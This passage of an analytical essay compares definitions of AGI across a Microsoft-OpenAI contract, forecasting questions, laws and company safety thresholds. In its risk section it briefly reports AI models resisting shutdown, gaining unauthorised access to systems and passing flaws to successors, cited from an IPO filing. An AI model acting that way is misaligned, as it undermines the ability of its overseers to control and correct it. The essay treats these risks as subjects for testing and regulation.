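Neither company disclosed who would sit on the panel, and *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* notes that this left open which criteria the experts would use. Independent experts can remove a conflict of interest, but the definition would still leave unclear whether physical work counts. Suppose physical work earns 40% of all wages, and a system can do none of it but 80% of the rest by value. The system does 80% of the work if the panel excludes physical work but 48%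 if the panel includes it, so two honest panels could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

Before the panel existed, Microsoft would have had to challenge a bad-faith declaration through a long lawsuit. The Musk trial suggests how a court might have handled one. The Information reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and limited evidence about the dangers of AGI, because the question was whether OpenAI had broken its promises. A judge in a dispute over the clause would probably have preferred to focus on similar questions, such as whether the board had followed the agreed procedure honestly. But the judge could not have avoided the definition entirely, because Microsoft's rights depended on it.

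### What replaced the clause

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but they dropped both two months later. OpenAI's announcement (2026) doesn't mention AGI. It says that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported that the clause had been removed.

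Under the revised deal, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, including Amazon. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence but keeps a non-exclusive one through 2032, and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

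OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are capped at $38 billion, according to a report relayed by Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*. The Irish Times gives OpenAI's payment rate as 20%, so the payments would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, a point that a bookkeeper can identify.

Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. That clause had ceased to apply more than four months before Greg Brockman welcomed the AGI era in September. Had it still applied, Microsoft's lawyers would have read his remarks closely. Without it, he could leave users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

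Companies that still want a technological trigger in a contract should probably use a task-based definition, since they are trading the value of the work. The trigger could be, for example, a 50% pass rate on a new, secret set of freelance projects, judged by evaluators whom both sides pay and neither can dismiss. The arrangement would also need an end date in case no system passes. This test would not settle whether a system is AGI, but the contract would not need to use the term.

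### Two Metaculus questions and a panel

Forecasters have to write a definition years before anyone applies it. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has separate questions for a "weakly general" AI and for the first "general" one. Both require a single system to pass several tests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) instead asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about AI's performance at work.

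| | "Weakly general" (Metaculus) | "General" (Metaculus) | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine | No separate test |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of exam-style questions | No separate test |
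| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari | Mostly excluded |
| Median date | August 2028 | October 2032 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

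The Metaculus dates are from July 2026 and the Institute's are from a survey in April and May, so both sets predate Astra. The Institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists, so a 50% chance by 2050 on that assumption is about a 40% chance without it. This figure is approximate because it combines medians.

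The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates is the best evidence of how much wording matters. Each question has between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, many of them probably the same people. The harder question adds a robot and a much longer conversation, so its later date makes sense.

The further 15 to 18 years before the Institute's dates are harder to explain. The word "every" probably accounts for a good deal of the gap, since a system that beat the best professionals in 297 occupations out of 300 would still fail. Physical work can't be the reason, because the Institute's definition mostly excludes it, while the earlier Metaculus date requires a robot that can build a model car. Metaculus users may also be more optimistic about AI than the Institute's respondents. The Institute's experts and superforecasters gave dates only three years apart for the same wording, which suggests that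 expertise matters less than the definition. Measuring how much less would require putting all three questions to the same people. The result could be surprising, since Grace and colleagues found a 69-year gap between two milestones within one survey.

The Institute warned in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The Institute's 2050 date may therefore be too late even for its own definition.

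### When part of the test disappears

The "weakly general" question shows how hard a precise definition can become to apply over time. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019. Somebody could still organise a suitable test, since the wording requires one "of the type" that would win the prize, but they would have to choose the judges and the pass mark. Jones and Bergen's results show how much such choices matter.

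The score set by the mathematics requirement is now easy to reach, but the limit on training data is nearly impossible to meet. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 75th percentile. But the question also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which was a sensible precaution against memorised answers when the question was written. Companies now train models on huge collections of text from the internet, so a leading model's training data probably contains more than ten, and outsiders can't check.

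Once AI systems can easily meet one requirement of a definition, the date they satisfy the whole definition depends on the remaining requirements. For "weakly general" AI, those may involve a defunct contest, a limit on training data and a video game from 1984. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that learning the game wouldn't be a serious obstacle. The August 2028 median may therefore partly reflect when forecasters expect someone to run the official tests or Metaculus to accept a substitute.

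Question writers can reduce this problem by naming in advance a replacement for each test, or a person who will choose one. Another Metaculus question leaves more to its administrators' judgement. It asks when an AI will pass a Turing test of at least two hours in which the judges and the human witnesses are all experts on how AI systems fail. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five witnesses, a judge only has to rate it above the least convincing one. If the judges could not tell the machine from the people at all, about five in six would do so, so a machine could be noticeably worse than a person and still pass. Using experts makes this test much harder than earlier ones, but the scoring rule offsets some of that difficulty.

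A forecast should use a definition from the family that fits the plan it serves. A government preparing for unemployment needs to know when AI will be able to do paid work, and the Institute's definition is closer to that than a video game score is. Someone who wants a question that can be resolved without dispute may still prefer the video game score.

### Laws that do without the term

The EU AI Act of 2024 can be applied without deciding whether a system is AGI. It regulates the "general-purpose AI model", a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This resembles a task-based definition with a low threshold, because it requires breadth but doesn't compare the model with people. A chatbot can therefore qualify even if it performs far worse than a skilled worker.

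The EU's AI Act adds stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though a company can contest the presumption. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26. Both thresholds measure the computing used in training rather than the model's capabilities, so an efficient model could stay below them and still be dangerous. But a company can estimate the computing before training begins, when it can't yet test the model's work.

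Some official texts define AGI. The International AI Safety Report (2025), which some 30 countries backed, describes it as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. This definition has no legal consequences, so it can leave "human performance" undefined, but a law that imposed duties on AGI developers would have to define the term.

AI companies' own safety policies mostly use thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named Astra as the first model to reach this level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only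 a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, whereas Brockman's remark about AGI two days later did not restrict anyone's access.

These thresholds share a weakness with the 2019 clause, because the company that writes the rule also applies it. But declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations, whereas declaring a model dangerous loses a company customers. A company's announcement that its model has crossed a danger threshold is therefore fairly credible, and a claim that the model hasn't crossed one deserves more checking. For example, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, but that, in Anthropic's judgement, the model has not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That judgement may be right, but an outside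 panel should review it.

### Which risks each family would catch

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These include criminals using models to develop weapons, models resisting shutdown or gaining access to other people's systems, and models passing flaws on to the successors they help build. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* also lists economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies caused. The table suggests how useful each family of definitions would be for warning of these risks.

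| Risk | Task-based | Capability-based | Autonomy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic disruption | Early, if the tasks resemble real jobs | Perhaps earlier, but with little detail about which jobs | Only once systems can work unattended |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | Usually missed | Partly, since specialised know-how may not be on the list | Missed if a person directs each step |
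| Resisting shutdown or breaking into other systems | Missed if testers score only the finished work | Mostly missed | Early, if testers record unauthorised actions |
| Flaws passed on to later models | Only if the tasks include AI research | Weak warning | Early, if the tests include long research projects |

Misuse is the clearest risk that all three kinds of definition miss. A chemistry model that needed a person to guide every step could help someone make a weapon, but it wouldn't count as AGI under any of them because it would do only one kind of work, lack most mental abilities and have no autonomy. A regulator who waited for AGI would act too late, which is a good reason to set separate thresholds for biology and cybersecurity.

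A safety rule about unauthorised action needs an autonomy-based test, but the usual versions measure only how long a system can work alone. CBS News reports Anthropic's warning that misaligned behaviour could become more severe as models gain autonomy. A company advertising its agent would count a long unsupervised run as a success, but for a safety rule the run matters mainly as a measure of how much could go wrong before anyone notices.

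Separate thresholds cover only the dangers somebody has thought to list. A broadly capable system may have dangerous abilities that nobody has tested, so its breadth is a reason for caution even when it is below every threshold. A safety policy could use a low bar for generality to decide which models need testing, as the EU Act does, and specific thresholds to decide what a company may do with those models.

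### The case for dropping "AGI"

If people can write contracts, laws and safety policies without the term "AGI", perhaps researchers should abandon it too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to stop treating AGI as its main goal. They object that people use the term for different things, and also that a vague goal makes for poor experiments, because researchers can decide after seeing a result that it supports the goal. Almost any improved score would count as "progress towards AGI", whereas a team testing whether a model can keep a firm's books for a month could find that it can't.

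They also describe a "goal lottery", in which researchers pursue goals because of money or luck. Their examples include the chase for top benchmark scores and OpenAI's definition, which measures success by economic value without justifying that choice. They are "somewhat skeptical" even of ARC, Chollet's benchmark, because publicity turns it into another leaderboard. They use "generality debt" to mean putting off hard decisions by promising that a tool will be flexible. A developer who says a system will do anything doesn't have to decide whom it should serve, or test whether it works for them.

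They propose setting many specific goals, accepting different approaches, and letting more disciplines and communities help choose. The argument works well against a single goal for the whole field but is less convincing against the term AGI. They accept that privacy and fairness are contested too, and that this can be useful because it lets the concepts adapt. They also credit Morris and colleagues with discussing AGI without hiding the disagreement. If the field needs one unifying goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which would be even harder to test than AGI.

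*AGI is not a milestone* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) argues that nothing in particular happens when a system becomes AGI, whereas the first nuclear explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. An AI system changes the economy only as firms learn to use it, which can take decades, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments little to act on.

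A declaration of AGI under the OpenAI–Microsoft clause would have moved billions of dollars, but only because the two companies had written that consequence into a contract, and they later made concessions to remove it. The clause therefore does not refute the objection, which is weaker for AI research. If systems could do most of the work of building their successors, progress might speed up well before ordinary firms adopted them. Even then, the important event would be the automation of research, which a system could probably achieve without meeting every definition of AGI.

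Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has said that a destination can be vague up close and still give a direction. This seems right. A driver can head for London without knowing where the city officially begins, and can tell that Oxford is closer than Edinburgh. Similarly, most people would agree that Astra is closer to AGI than GPT-4 was, so a vague idea of AGI can still guide research or long-term planning. But a driver who must pay a charge on entering London needs to know exactly where the boundary is, and someone drafting a contract that depends on AGI needs a similarly exact definition.

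### Two substitutes

"Transformative AI" is the older of the two best-known alternatives. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy used the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on AI's effects, it avoids arguments about what intelligence is. It could cover many narrow systems taken together, but not a highly intelligent system that nobody used.

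A definition based on how much AI transforms the world suits a foundation deciding what to fund over several decades, because the foundation's plans depend on the extent of that change. It would be a poor trigger for a safety rule, since people could confirm the transformation only after it was well under way. It also doesn't settle how much change is enough. Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, even though they have records of it.

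The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "automated coder" for a system that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. This definition is task-based and covers only coding at such companies. A company could test whether a system qualifies by taking its programmers off coding for three months and checking whether its projects slowed down. Nobody would have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt the system or decide whether it understands its code.

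"Automated coder" is a much narrower term than AGI, and its importance depends on what limits AI research. If coding is the main limit, an automated coder could soon lead to far more capable systems. If the main limits are choosing experiments and getting enough computing power, the effect would be smaller, just as faster coding elsewhere has increased software releases much less than the amount of code written. A forecaster who uses the term should therefore give a date for the automated coder and a separate estimate of how much it would speed up research.
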